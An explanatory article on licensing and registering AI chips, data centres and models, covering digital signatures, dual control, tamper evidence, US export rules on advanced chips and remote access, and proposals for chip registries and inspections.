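# Licensing AI chips, computing clusters and AI models through registries and dual control

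## What is licensed, and what a registry and dual control do

Licensing in artificial intelligence (AI) refers to the rules and technical systems that a government, chip maker or AI company uses to decide who may own an AI chip, run a large group of such chips or put an AI model into service. Some of these systems already operate, and others are only proposals. Most combine a licence, which an authority can grant or withhold, with a registry, an official list of chips, data centres or models that records the owner and status of each. Many add dual control, a rule that no person or body can grant the licence alone.

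### Chips, clusters and models

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a data-centre processor that does the huge volume of arithmetic behind modern AI. The best-known ones, such as the H100 from the US company Nvidia, descend from graphics chips and are still called GPUs (graphics processing units). A cluster is many chips working together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any amount of computing power that can be viewed as a single system, though in practice the chips usually sit close together because communication over distance is inefficient. Developers use a cluster to train a model, which produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Deployment means putting the trained model to use, for instance as a chatbot, often with many copies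 running at once.

Chips are easier to count than any other input to AI, partly because so few firms make them. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90%. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. Those figures date from 2020 to 2023. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI now have their own chip design projects, so the number of firms designing chips is growing.

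O'Gara and colleagues cite a figure that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000, so a register of them could exclude the chips in phones, cars and laptops. The buildings that house them are also easy to notice. A large data centre can cost several billion dollars, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 sites of Microsoft's and Google's class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023.

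A trained model is a file, so anyone who has it can easily copy it, and deleting the original leaves the copies in place. Running one copy takes relatively little computing power, so nobody can reliably find every computer that runs a given model. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Counting chips and listing data centres does not show which models run on them. Once a chip has left the country, the government also cannot shut off access to it, because only whoever physically has the chip can unplug it. In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Fist, Burga and Chilukuri wrote that exporters and US officials could not reliably tell who held AI chips after export. These limits are a large part of why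 people who want to license chips keep turning to cryptography.

### Notification, registration and licensing

A government can ask very different things of someone who owns AI hardware, and people often confuse the terms for them. Suppose a fictional company, Fellgate, is building a data centre for 20,000 AI chips.

Under a notification rule, Fellgate tells the ministry in writing how many chips it has and where they are, and can carry on regardless of any reply. Under registration, the ministry enters Fellgate's chips in an official list, and Fellgate must keep the entry accurate by reporting when it sells 500 chips or scraps a burnt-out one. Running unlisted chips is an offence. But an official must accept any complete form and cannot reject Fellgate as an unsuitable owner. Under licensing, Fellgate cannot run the chips until the ministry agrees. The ministry can refuse, attach conditions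 such as a ban on resale, or revoke the licence later.

These categories overlap. A licensing authority nearly always needs a registry, since it has to know which chips its permission covers. And a registrar who can remove Fellgate from the list for misconduct has, in effect, a licensing power. A law's label is therefore a poor guide to what it does, and it is better to look at whether the law lets anyone refuse permission.

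*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed and existing mechanisms, groups the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order under "compute licensing and registration". Neither is a licence in the sense used here, because on Ansari's description neither makes developers wait for permission. The Act puts extra duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The executive order required reports from developers and cloud companies above certain thresholds, until a later order revoked it in January 2025.

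"Licence" also has two meanings. A legal licence is permission from an authority, without which an export, a purchase or a use is unlawful. US export licences for chips are the main example. A cryptographic licence is a small digitally signed file that a chip checks before it will work. O'Gara and colleagues call this file "unrelated" to export approvals, and a chip can have either kind of licence without the other. If the ministry revokes Fellgate's legal licence, the 20,000 chips keep running until somebody comes to enforce the decision. If a thief takes a chip together with a file that is valid for another month, the chip keeps running for that month even though the thief is using it illegally.

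### Signatures, device identity and provisioning

A digital signature makes a cryptographic licence hard to forge. Under the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), each signer has a pair of matching keys, which are large numbers. The signer signs with the private key and keeps it secret. Anyone can have the public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to make them.

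Signing takes two steps. A computer first reduces the document to a short number, the digest, by a method under which any change to the text changes the digest. It then transforms the digest with the private key. This example uses RSA, one of the methods that NIST approves, with unrealistically small numbers and without the padding that real systems first add to the digest. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and Fellgate's licence file has the digest 4. The ministry raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The chip raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. This matches the digest that the chip computes from the file, so it accepts the licence. If Fellgate has changed "30 days" to "300 days", the chip computes a different digest, say 9, which doesn't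 match the 4 from the signature, so it rejects the file.

Toy keys are useless because anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the 7. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which no publicly known method can factor in any useful time.

A valid signature proves that somebody used the private key, but not that they were authorised to. NIST notes that the security of a signature system depends on keeping private keys secret, and that a product can conform to its standard and still be insecure. A thief who copied the ministry's signing key could write licences that no chip could distinguish from genuine ones.

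The same mathematics can give a chip a device identity, a number or key fixed at manufacture that distinguishes it from every other chip. A private key inside the silicon is much harder to copy than a serial number on the casing, and a registry can list the matching public key. To check a chip's identity, a verifier sends it a fresh random number, the chip signs the number, and the verifier tests the signature against the listed key. In attestation, the chip signs a statement about both its identity and the software it runs. Ansari writes that Nvidia's H100 already has the components for this, with keys fused into the chip at the factory and a start-up process that runs only firmware (the chip's built-in software) with a valid signature.

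All of this fails if the owner can extract a chip's private key. O'Gara and colleagues describe how this would defeat location checks. The owner reads the key from one chip and loads it onto a second, located where the owner wants the first to appear to be. The second chip then answers the checks as if it were the first.

Provisioning takes place between manufacture and use, and gives a checked machine the keys, certificates or software it needs to enter service. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given machine. At Fellgate, a technician might unpack a server and look for signs of tampering, the server would attest to its identity and firmware, and an official would compare the identity with the registry. Only then would the ministry issue a certificate or a licence file. Provisioning is a tempting target for attackers because a doctored machine that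 gets through it holds genuine credentials and will pass later checks of them.

### Dual control

If one signing key can license every chip in a country, one bribed official is enough to misuse it. Dual control is the usual remedy. The RFC Editor's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007) defines it as a procedure in which two or more entities act together "such that no single entity acting alone can access that resource". The PCI Security Standards Council, the payment-card industry's standards body, adds in its glossary entry *dual control* that when staff generate, carry or load a key by hand, they must divide knowledge of it among themselves. The general form is a quorum, in which any k of n named holders must agree.

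Organisations often use the name "dual control" for something weaker, in which a job is divided into stages and one person performs each stage alone. NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry on separation of duty, gives the example that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. At the ministry, one official might inspect Fellgate while another signs the licence. Anyone who steals the second official's key can then sign licences for data centres that nobody has inspected, unless something else forces the inspection to happen. Under dual control, the signature itself takes two people, so the stolen key is useless without the other one. NIST treats the two-person rule as one form of separation of duty, so the terms overlap, but the two arrangements still differ in what a thief can do with a single stolen credential.

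A licence can carry two signatures even though only one official has assessed it. NIST's glossary also defines *dual authorization*, which requires each of the two people to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. An official who countersigns 400 licence files in one afternoon, with no means of reading them, does not meet that standard.

Dual control also doesn't help much when an attacker can reach both people. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history of the practice for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, opens with two robberies. In 1983 robbers at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow poured liquid accelerant over the two guards who held the vault's keys and combinations, and left with three tons of gold. An insider had told them which guards to threaten. In 2004 a gang in Northern Ireland seized relatives of two Northern Bank officials who had vault keys, and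 the two men let the gang in to take £26.5 million. In both cases, the two holders worked in the same building and the robbers knew who they were. It would be harder to coerce both holders if they were in different organisations or countries.

In *NIST SP 800-53*, a US federal catalogue of security controls reprinted by G5 Cybersecurity, NIST advises organisations that use dual control to consider rotating the approval duty among staff to make collusion harder. It also advises them to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals when an emergency calls for an immediate response.

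### Tampering and failure

Most chip security protects an owner from outsiders. Here the owner is the potential attacker, and has the chip and as much time as the attack needs. O'Gara and colleagues define the relevant terms largely by what an attacker can afford. A tamper-proof device would defeat every attacker who matters. According to *Tamper Evidence*, an entry in a technical reference work, engineers regard "tamper-proof" as an aspiration, though marketing departments like the word. Tamper resistance raises the cost of an attack beyond the budget of some attackers but not all. Tamper evidence lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that somebody has interfered, but does not prevent the interference. A device can also respond to an attack, for example by deleting its keys when somebody opens the enclosure.

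Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for governing AI hardware, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material. Tamper evidence seems right for a treaty between states that let inspectors in. But it does little about smuggled chips, since a broken seal helps only if someone who would act on it sees it.

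A single point of failure is a component whose theft, breakdown or abuse defeats or halts the whole system, such as a lone signing key. Ansari finds another in designs that put all enforcement into one guard processor inside a sealed case. A single box is easier to armour than thousands of small circuits spread across a chip, but an attacker needs to defeat only that box.

Designers also have to choose whether a chip that cannot reach its licensing authority keeps working (fails open) or stops (fails closed). Engineers sometimes say "fail-safe", but the RFC Editor gives that term two definitions and calls them opposing design alternatives, since one protects the security of the system and the other protects property and life at some risk to security. If Fellgate's chips fail open, Fellgate can escape the ministry's control by unplugging a cable. If they fail closed, a fault at the ministry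 or an attack on it stops all 20,000 chips and any hospital or bank services that rely on them. Time-limited licences are a compromise. A licence file that lasts 30 days lets the chips run through a short outage, but it also gives a thief up to 30 days of use.

### What to ask of a licensing system

A registry needs a way to link each record to the chip it describes. CNAS cites a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. The inspectors had seen real chips, but nothing kept the record accurate once the chips left. A label, a customs form and a key inside the silicon each provide some link between record and chip, and they differ mostly in how hard that link is to break.

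The people who must agree to grant a licence can differ from those who must agree to withdraw it. If a ministry needs three signatures to license a data centre but only one to shut it down, dual control applies only to the licensing decision.

A breakdown in licensing is at least visible. If someone steals the private signing key, somebody has to replace the matching public key in every chip already sold, which is impossible if the maker has hardwired it into the silicon. Abuse by the licensing authority itself is harder to catch, because its signatures pass every check.

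## US export licences for chips and data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the largest legal licensing system for AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act gives BIS power over exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", in which an item already abroad changes user or use without crossing a border. Shipping without a required licence can bring a penalty of up to twice the value of the deal. In February 2026, the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments to China worth about $126 million, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

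### From the 2022 controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

The chip rules began on 7 October 2022, when BIS restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022) lists two new "foreign direct product rules". Such rules extend US law to goods that foreign factories make with US technology, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a reseller ships from Singapore to Malaysia can still need a US licence. A year later, BIS widened the list of countries and stopped using the speed of a chip's connections to other chips as a test, according to Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing* (2023).

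The main measure is now total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates it by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832 (989.5 × 16), the figure in The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

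In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into tiers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) names 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, whose buyers needed no individual licence. Buyers in many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, while BIS would normally refuse applications for the most sensitive countries (a "presumption of denial"). Outside the embargoed countries, a single buyer could also receive chips totalling up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

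The rule also created two kinds of approved data-centre operator. A "universal" operator from the United States or an ally could build almost anywhere with one approval, but had to keep at least 75% of its controlled computing power in the US and allied countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. A "national" operator got approval for named locations up to a set size. According to CustomsMobile, which reprints the federal code, a universal operator also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. These conditions would have given BIS something close to a registry, with a list of trusted operators and a running record of where their chips were.

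BIS never enforced the rule. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore it, arguing that it would burden US firms and offend dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". BIS promised a replacement, which took 18 months to arrive. In the meantime, sellers were unsure which of the older restrictions still applied to the foreign offices of Chinese companies. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the Commerce Department issued guidance over a weekend in 2026 that sales to those offices did need a licence. By then nobody could say publicly how many chips had been shipped, and the guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had.

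### H200 sales to China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the US would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. BIS put this into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 (Federal Register 2026). For qualifying chips, the rule replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, so BIS and the other reviewing agencies can still refuse a licence.

A chip qualifies if its TPP is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of 20,919, while Nvidia's newer B200 is far over the limit, at about 36,000.

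The exporter must then show that its sales of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its sales to US customers since launch. If Nvidia has sold 600,000 H200s for use in the US, it can send up to 300,000 to China. The rule states the cap in total processing performance (TPP), but for a single chip model this is equivalent to counting chips. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay any US order or take factory capacity away from chips for US users.

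The Chinese buyer has to describe its physical security and how it screens its customers. If it plans to rent the chips out, the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users who are located, or whose parent companies are located, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. Military and weapons users may not have access. The buyer must also promise not to pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. That promise is very hard to police because copies of the weights do not pass through customs.

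Before each shipment, an independent US laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application stated. The laboratory can have no stake in the deal beyond its fee, and it may test a sample of each batch. This would catch an exporter who tried to ship a faster chip under an H200 licence, but the laboratory does not have to record which individual chips went to which buyer. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that chips arriving in the United States for the test would presumably incur a 25% import tariff.

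BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That is hard to believe for a form that has to cover supply forecasts, customer screening, site security and a list of remote users.

Oddly, the rule also allows case-by-case review when a Chinese company wants H200s in Shanghai, but the company still faces a presumption of denial if it wants the same chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia.

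### The 12,000,000 TPP threshold

Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia chips could often rent time on them over the internet from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that one of these data-centre companies, Singapore-based Megaspeed, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026.

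BIS responded on 16 November 2026 with an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect three days later. The agency takes comments on such a rule after it takes effect, in this case until 19 January 2027. The rule's central provision requires exporters to get a licence before shipping advanced chips or servers to any data centre outside the United States if they know that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from the restricted countries. Those are Macau and more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

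At 15,832 per H100, 757 chips stay below the 12,000,000 threshold and 758 cross it. The National Law Review gives equivalent figures for newer hardware of 334 B200s, or four of Nvidia's GB300 racks, which hold 72 chips each. This threshold is low by industry standards, and less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one customer buy in a year without a licence, but it is still a useful amount of computing. If 757 H100s run for a year at 40% of their peak speed, they perform about 9 × 10^24 operations, just short of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

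Suppose that Fellgate, the fictional company with 20,000 chips, runs H100s in Norway and rents 700 of them to a Chinese games studio. It needs no licence. If the studio rents 60 more, the total rises to 760 chips, or 12,032,320 TPP, and anyone who wants to sell Fellgate another advanced server has to apply to BIS, even though the studio uses less than 4% of the site's chips. Fellgate also needs permission, because BIS treats a switch from a permitted to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer. A data centre can therefore need authorisation for chips that it installed years ago and has not moved.

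Fellgate cannot stay under the threshold by putting 400 of the studio's chips in one building and 360 in another. BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share work or resources as a single pool, and a digital link is enough to make them linked. But the studio could rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected companies, Fellgate and four competitors, and none of them would exceed the threshold under this definition. Training one large model across the five would be awkward and might itself link their sites. Serving copies of a finished model to users would be much easier to split up.

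Law firms also describe the count differently. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the access that covered "companies" receive, which suggests one total for all of a data centre's Chinese customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the total for each customer group. If Fellgate rents 500 H100s each to two unrelated Chinese firms, it exceeds the limit only if the two customers are counted together.

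The rule exempts a data centre that provides computing only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, if the supplier files a report. But Katten points out that the rule's preamble seems to require the operators of these data centres to get a licence after 90 days anyway. There is a bigger gap within the United States. Chips in a US data centre have not left the country, so the new rule by its terms does not stop a Chinese company from renting them, as The National Law Review notes.

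### Knowing the customer's customer

The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, which may give exporters a reason to avoid finding out more. To counter this, BIS now requires an exporter to obtain the foreign data centre's own records of its customer checks. These must cover whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or through other companies. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

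Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one, so checking the name on the contract is not enough. If an Irish firm rents 800 H100s from Fellgate to train a model for a client in Shenzhen, Fellgate's supplier is supposed to learn about the client from Fellgate, which has to learn about it from the Irish firm.

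Every statement in this chain comes from someone with a reason to make the sale. The presumption works well when information is missing, but much less well against a well-prepared lie, such as a shell company whose owner on paper is a local resident, because both the data centre and the supplier will then have a complete file to show BIS.

A separate test applies to smaller sites. BIS interprets a 2023 rule on exports "for an entity" based in China as covering any data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. A site with 100 chips that rents 60 of them to one Chinese customer would be covered, even though it is far below 12,000,000 TPP.

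### New destinations and deadlines

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. According to Holland & Knight, the requirement also covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved organisations. In July, BIS had cleared the UAE government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence.

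According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries "in consultation with" the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This falls short of dual control because the official consulted has no veto.

Buyers in the five countries are exempt if they or their ultimate parents have their headquarters in the United States, so Microsoft can equip a data centre in Johor without applying for a licence. The supplier must report each such sale to BIS by the first business day of the following month. A second article in The National Law Review (2026) lists the report's contents, which do not include serial numbers: the parties and their parents, the destination and end users, the export classification, the product name and stock code, the TPP, the quantity and the date.

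Data centres that already sell "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. A pending application to BIS is not enough. Operators who miss the deadline risk restrictions on future exports to them, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). WilmerHale notes that the rule neither defines "significant" nor identifies the prohibition from which the licences would exempt operators.

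### Approved and authorised chip designers

Chinese firms can also design their own AI chips and have a foreign factory make them, perhaps ordering through a company that hides their involvement. The factory sees the design files but may not know who the chips are for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to address this in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under this rule, the factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise, for example by showing that the designer is trustworthy.

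An "approved" designer has applied to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), been cleared by the interagency End-user Review Committee and been added to a published list. An "authorised" designer has a weaker, temporary status that depends on meeting set criteria. In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the application deadline from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, applicants can count as authorised for 180 days.

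Under the November rule, factories and packaging companies now need a licence to send a restricted AI chip to any destination if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight warn that this affects Israeli designers immediately, because authorised status is open only to firms from Taiwan and certain groups of countries, none of which include Israel. For Israeli designers that rely on factories subject to US rules, the list of approved designers therefore works much like a licence to be in the AI chip business.

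### Whether BIS can license remote access

BIS has for years told cloud companies that the law did not cover what they sold. WilmerHale quotes its guidance that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over this kind of service, and critics can fairly ask why it wanted a new statute if it already had that power. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the House passed a bill on remote access after its sponsor, Michael Lawler, had said that existing controls on physical exports did not cover remote access. Congress has not enacted the change.

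BIS responds that it is still licensing chips, and it calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Export law has long made permission to ship an item depend on how the buyer will use it, as with items for nuclear or missile programmes. On this view, renting to a Chinese company is another use that can make a shipment unlawful.

The argument seems strong for new shipments, where a physical chip crosses a border and the exporter can ask beforehand how it will be used. It is weaker for chips that are already installed. When Fellgate rents 60 more H100s to its studio, the chips stay where they are and no new party takes possession of them. Only the people logging in change, so the rental looks very much like the service that BIS used to consider outside its reach.

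BIS's reading of the 2023 rule is even more contentious. In the preamble, BIS wrote that the rule "is not, and has never been limited" to Chinese companies that receive the chips themselves. If so, data centres that rented mostly to Chinese customers may have been involved in violations for three years, and BIS urges such companies to report themselves. The National Law Review mocks the claim that the rule always had this scope. Still, companies have an incentive to report themselves. The German company Bosch, which reported its own unlicensed sales of about $72 million to Huawei, paid BIS a penalty of half that sum, whereas Applied Materials paid twice the value of its shipments. Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer before reporting.

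### After delivery

Once the chips arrive, BIS depends on what people tell it and on what investigators find in person, which can be slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Its agents visited sites with Singaporean police, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal side. In November 2026 it was still unclear whether chips had gone on to China, which Megaspeed denies. The Tech Portal mentions reports that US authorities hid trackers in some shipments, which suggests that the paperwork is unreliable.

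Without serial numbers, an inspector visiting a site also cannot tell whether the chips there are the ones that were reported. If a supplier has reported 2,000 H100s for a hall in Malaysia and the inspector counts 2,000 there, they could be other chips borrowed for the day, a trick similar to the one in the shell-company case that CNAS described. The inspector learns even less about remote use from counting hardware, because the same rack can serve a hospital in the morning and a restricted company in the afternoon. The evidence of that use is in the operator's own logs and invoices.

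This system fails open, in the sense used in the previous section, so BIS has to pressure companies. It can fine those involved in evasion, block their next purchase or put them on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. It has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. A cloud company that needs Nvidia's newest chips every year has much more to lose from these penalties than a shell company that needs only one delivery.

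## Registries of AI chips

If BIS had a list of every exported chip by serial number, an inspector could check whether the chips in a data center are the ones the supplier reported. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) proposed such a list, with random checks on whether owners still had their chips. Three months later, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Fist and Grunewald, 2023) worked out the details.

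Without a registry, estimates of chip smuggling are very uncertain. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000, the middle of a simulated range, but says the true figure could be in the tens or the hundreds of thousands.

### From the factory to the shredder

Suppose that Fellgate, the fictional data-centre company, buys its 20,000 H100s under a registry. Each chip's entry begins at the factory, where TSMC burns a number into the silicon. Nvidia then records the first buyer, often a company that builds servers with eight chips in each. That company sells the servers to a distributor, which sells them to Fellgate, and the registry records each new owner. Both buyer and seller should have to confirm each sale. Otherwise a seller could falsely record a sale of 500 chips by naming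 a buyer who knew nothing about it.

Fellgate might have to report moving chips from Norway to Portugal, depending on the version of the CNAS plan. The 2023 version would require owners to report chips that they resell, lose or destroy, but does not mention moves between an owner's sites. The 2025 version adds changes of location that involve a foreign country.

Repairs would generate much of the paperwork. CNAS roughly estimates that 5% of these chips fail each year under heavy use. For Fellgate, that means about 1,000 broken chips a year, or 20 a week, and each replacement changes two registry entries. A dishonest owner could also claim that a missing chip had failed.

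The last event is destruction, which is hard to verify because little may remain to inspect. If the registry requires only a statement that 300 chips were shredded, Fellgate can sell them instead. The registrar could ask for the remains, or require an independent recycler to confirm each chip's number.

### Electronic chip IDs

The number in the silicon is probably an electronic chip ID (ECID), which follows an industry standard from 2013. An ECID typically records the production lot, the wafer (the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips) and the chip's position on that wafer, according to Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. Cankaya infers from industry practice that TSMC uses this standard or something similar.

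The factory writes the ID by blowing tiny fuses before it packages the chip, and nobody can restore a blown fuse without opening the package. If an intact fuse stands for 0 and a blown one for 1, an owner can change the ID 0101 to 0111 or 1101 by blowing another fuse, but not to 0011, because that would mean repairing the second fuse. A smuggler can therefore spoil an ID easily but can rarely change it to that of another listed chip. Writing an arbitrary ID would require stripping off the package and rebuilding the circuit with a focused ion beam, and a laboratory could look for signs of repackaging afterwards.

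An inspector can read a chip's ECID without opening the chip's package by connecting an inexpensive adapter to four or five test pins on the circuit board. However, anyone who has read the ECID can build a circuit that returns the same ID, so a dummy board could fool an inspector who relies only on the pins. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider basic serial numbers too weak against a determined adversary and suggest giving each chip a private key or a physical feature that is very hard to copy.

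### A published fingerprint of TSMC's records

A registry can only be complete if someone knows which chips exist. TSMC's production records are the obvious source, but an employee who helps smugglers could delete chips from them. Insider wrongdoing of this kind is plausible, given that in August 2025 the Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of manufacturing secrets.

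Cankaya proposes that TSMC use a Merkle tree to publish a fingerprint of its records. TSMC computes a digest of each chip's record, the same kind of short number that a digital signature uses. For four chips with the digests A, B, C and D, TSMC joins A and B and computes a digest of the pair, does the same with C and D, and then computes one more digest from the two results. It publishes only this final number, the root. If someone later alters the third chip's record, C changes, which changes the digest of C and D and therefore the root, so the root no longer matches the published one.

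With the tree, TSMC can also prove that a single chip is in its records without showing the rest. For the third chip, it gives the inspector the chip's record, along with D and the digest of A and B, and the inspector uses them to recompute the root. In a batch of a million chips, the proof needs only 20 digests. TSMC should first mix a random number into each record, because ECIDs follow a pattern and someone who had D could otherwise guess the fourth chip's ID and check the guess against D.

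This would cost TSMC almost nothing, but it protects records only after TSMC publishes the root. If TSMC had left 10,000 chips out of the original record, the root would still match that record. Cankaya calls this scenario contrived, since someone would have had to hide the chips before governments wanted secret ones. That seems fair for old chips, but it is less convincing for chips TSMC makes now, when smuggling is already lucrative and governments are discussing how to track hardware.

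Chip factories also make more pieces of silicon than end up in working processors. The 2025 CNAS paper cites reports that TSMC made 2 to 3 million pieces of silicon for Huawei's Ascend processors. It calculates that these would yield 750,000 to 1,125,000 finished processors, because each processor uses two pieces and a quarter of the assemblies fail. A registry that starts from TSMC's records would therefore need reliable records of scrapped chips, or a packaging company could write off good chips as failures and sell them.

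### Who keeps the list and which chips count

Fist and Grunewald designed their registry to catch smugglers, so BIS would keep it and it would cover export-controlled chips sold abroad. Exporters would supply the data as a condition of a licence that BIS would normally grant. Fist and Grunewald suggest exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer. The leaner 2025 version requires a report within a month, but only when more than 100 controlled items change owner or location and a foreign party or place is involved. An eight-chip server may count as one item, so a shipment of 800 chips could go unreported, and a seller could split a larger order to avoid reporting it. BIS could start without new money or powers, which is an advantage for an agency that, according to CNAS, had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

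Convergence Analysis, a research group, examined a broader US registry in 2024. BIS would again keep the list, but chips would enter it at manufacture, whether or not they were exported. The group thought this would be easy to enforce because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market, so BIS would need to deal with only two or three companies. Most other designers kept their chips and rented out access to them. A registry that relied on the big sellers would miss those chips, and this gap has probably grown as more cloud companies design their own chips.

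Resales abroad are the harder part of that plan. If a Malaysian company sells chips to an Indonesian one, the US can require a report only by extending its foreign direct product rules much further. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to this as American surveillance.

Scher and Thiergart instead ask how the US and China could check each other's compliance with a treaty on AI. Neither would trust a list that the other kept, so owners would report their chips and the chips' locations to a central regulator, and inspectors would verify a random sample. For simplicity, Scher and Thiergart use the US export rules' definition of an AI chip, but they warn that the definition may become outdated. If someone found a way to train large models on many gaming chips, a registry of data-centre chips would miss the gaming chips.

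They also propose a registry of data centres, including sites that have no AI chips now but could install them later. They suggest a threshold of about 1 megawatt, enough for roughly 1,000 H100s. Thousands or tens of thousands of sites would exceed it. But they would rather track chips than buildings. A government could fairly easily hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Most data centres have no AI chips, and fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones.

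A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk considered a government agency the most plausible keeper of a registry, but also suggested an industry association or an independent watchdog. A private body could not fine anyone, so it would need another way to make owners comply. One option is a refundable deposit, say 5% of the chip's price, which the maker pays at manufacture and the registered owner gets back over five years. On a $40,000 chip that is $2,000, or $400 a year. This might encourage honest owners to report on time, but losing $2,000 per chip would hardly deter smugglers, given that the Chinese buyer in the shell-company case CNAS described ordered 2,400 chips for $120 million, or $50,000 each.

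### How many chips to inspect

Under the 2023 CNAS plan, BIS would select chips at random every two weeks and tell their owners to mail them to one of 30 US trade offices worldwide. Staff would read each chip's ID, look for tampering and use the parcel's receipts to check where it came from. The owner would get the chip back a day or two after it arrived.

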